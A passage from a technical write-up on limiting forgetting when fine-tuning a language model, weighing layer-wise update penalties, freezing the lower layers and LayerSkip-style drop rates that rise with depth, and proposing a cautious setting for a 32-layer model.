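| LoRA | 23.1 | 61.3 |
| LoRA with the layered penalty | 28.3 | 65.6 |

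The penalised model learned more and kept most of its earlier score. However, the original model scored only about five points above chance on MMLU, so its score had little room to fall. The comparison also does not show whether a uniform penalty would have done as well. All the tracing and single-layer results come from one 7-billion-parameter model that is old by current standards.

Other work broadly supports the view that the early layers matter. Gromov and colleagues also suggested that shallow layers store knowledge. LlamaFlex's router kept the first seven layers and the last one even in its smallest model. In the 50% model, it dropped only the 13th and 31st layers. Hu and colleagues, however, cite studies that place knowledge of specific fields in the middle layers and low-level patterns in the first ones.

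#### Sparing a layer from dropping and from change

L2-LoRA's results are about changing layers' weights, so they support freezing the lower layers or penalising updates to them. The evidence doesn't clearly support drop rates that rise with depth, as in LayerSkip, because a low drop rate ensures that a layer runs but doesn't stop its weights from changing.

Drop rates that rise with depth could even make forgetting worse. LayerSkip uses them to make the model depend less on its later layers. If the upper layers are sometimes missing, fine-tuning may train the new skill into the lower ones, which are always there. According to Zhang and colleagues, new training does the most harm and the least good in those layers. The fall in MMLU after LayerSkip is consistent with this, but the changes in data and the exit loss could also explain it, and no experiment has tested the idea.

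Freezing the lower layers would remove that risk. A cautious setting for a 32-layer model would freeze the first 11 layers and never drop them, drop each of the next 20 with probability 0.05, and always run the last one. On average, one layer would be missing per pass, and the full network would run in about 36% of passes. A second run with the same frozen layers and no dropping would show whether freezing alone accounts for all of the benefit.
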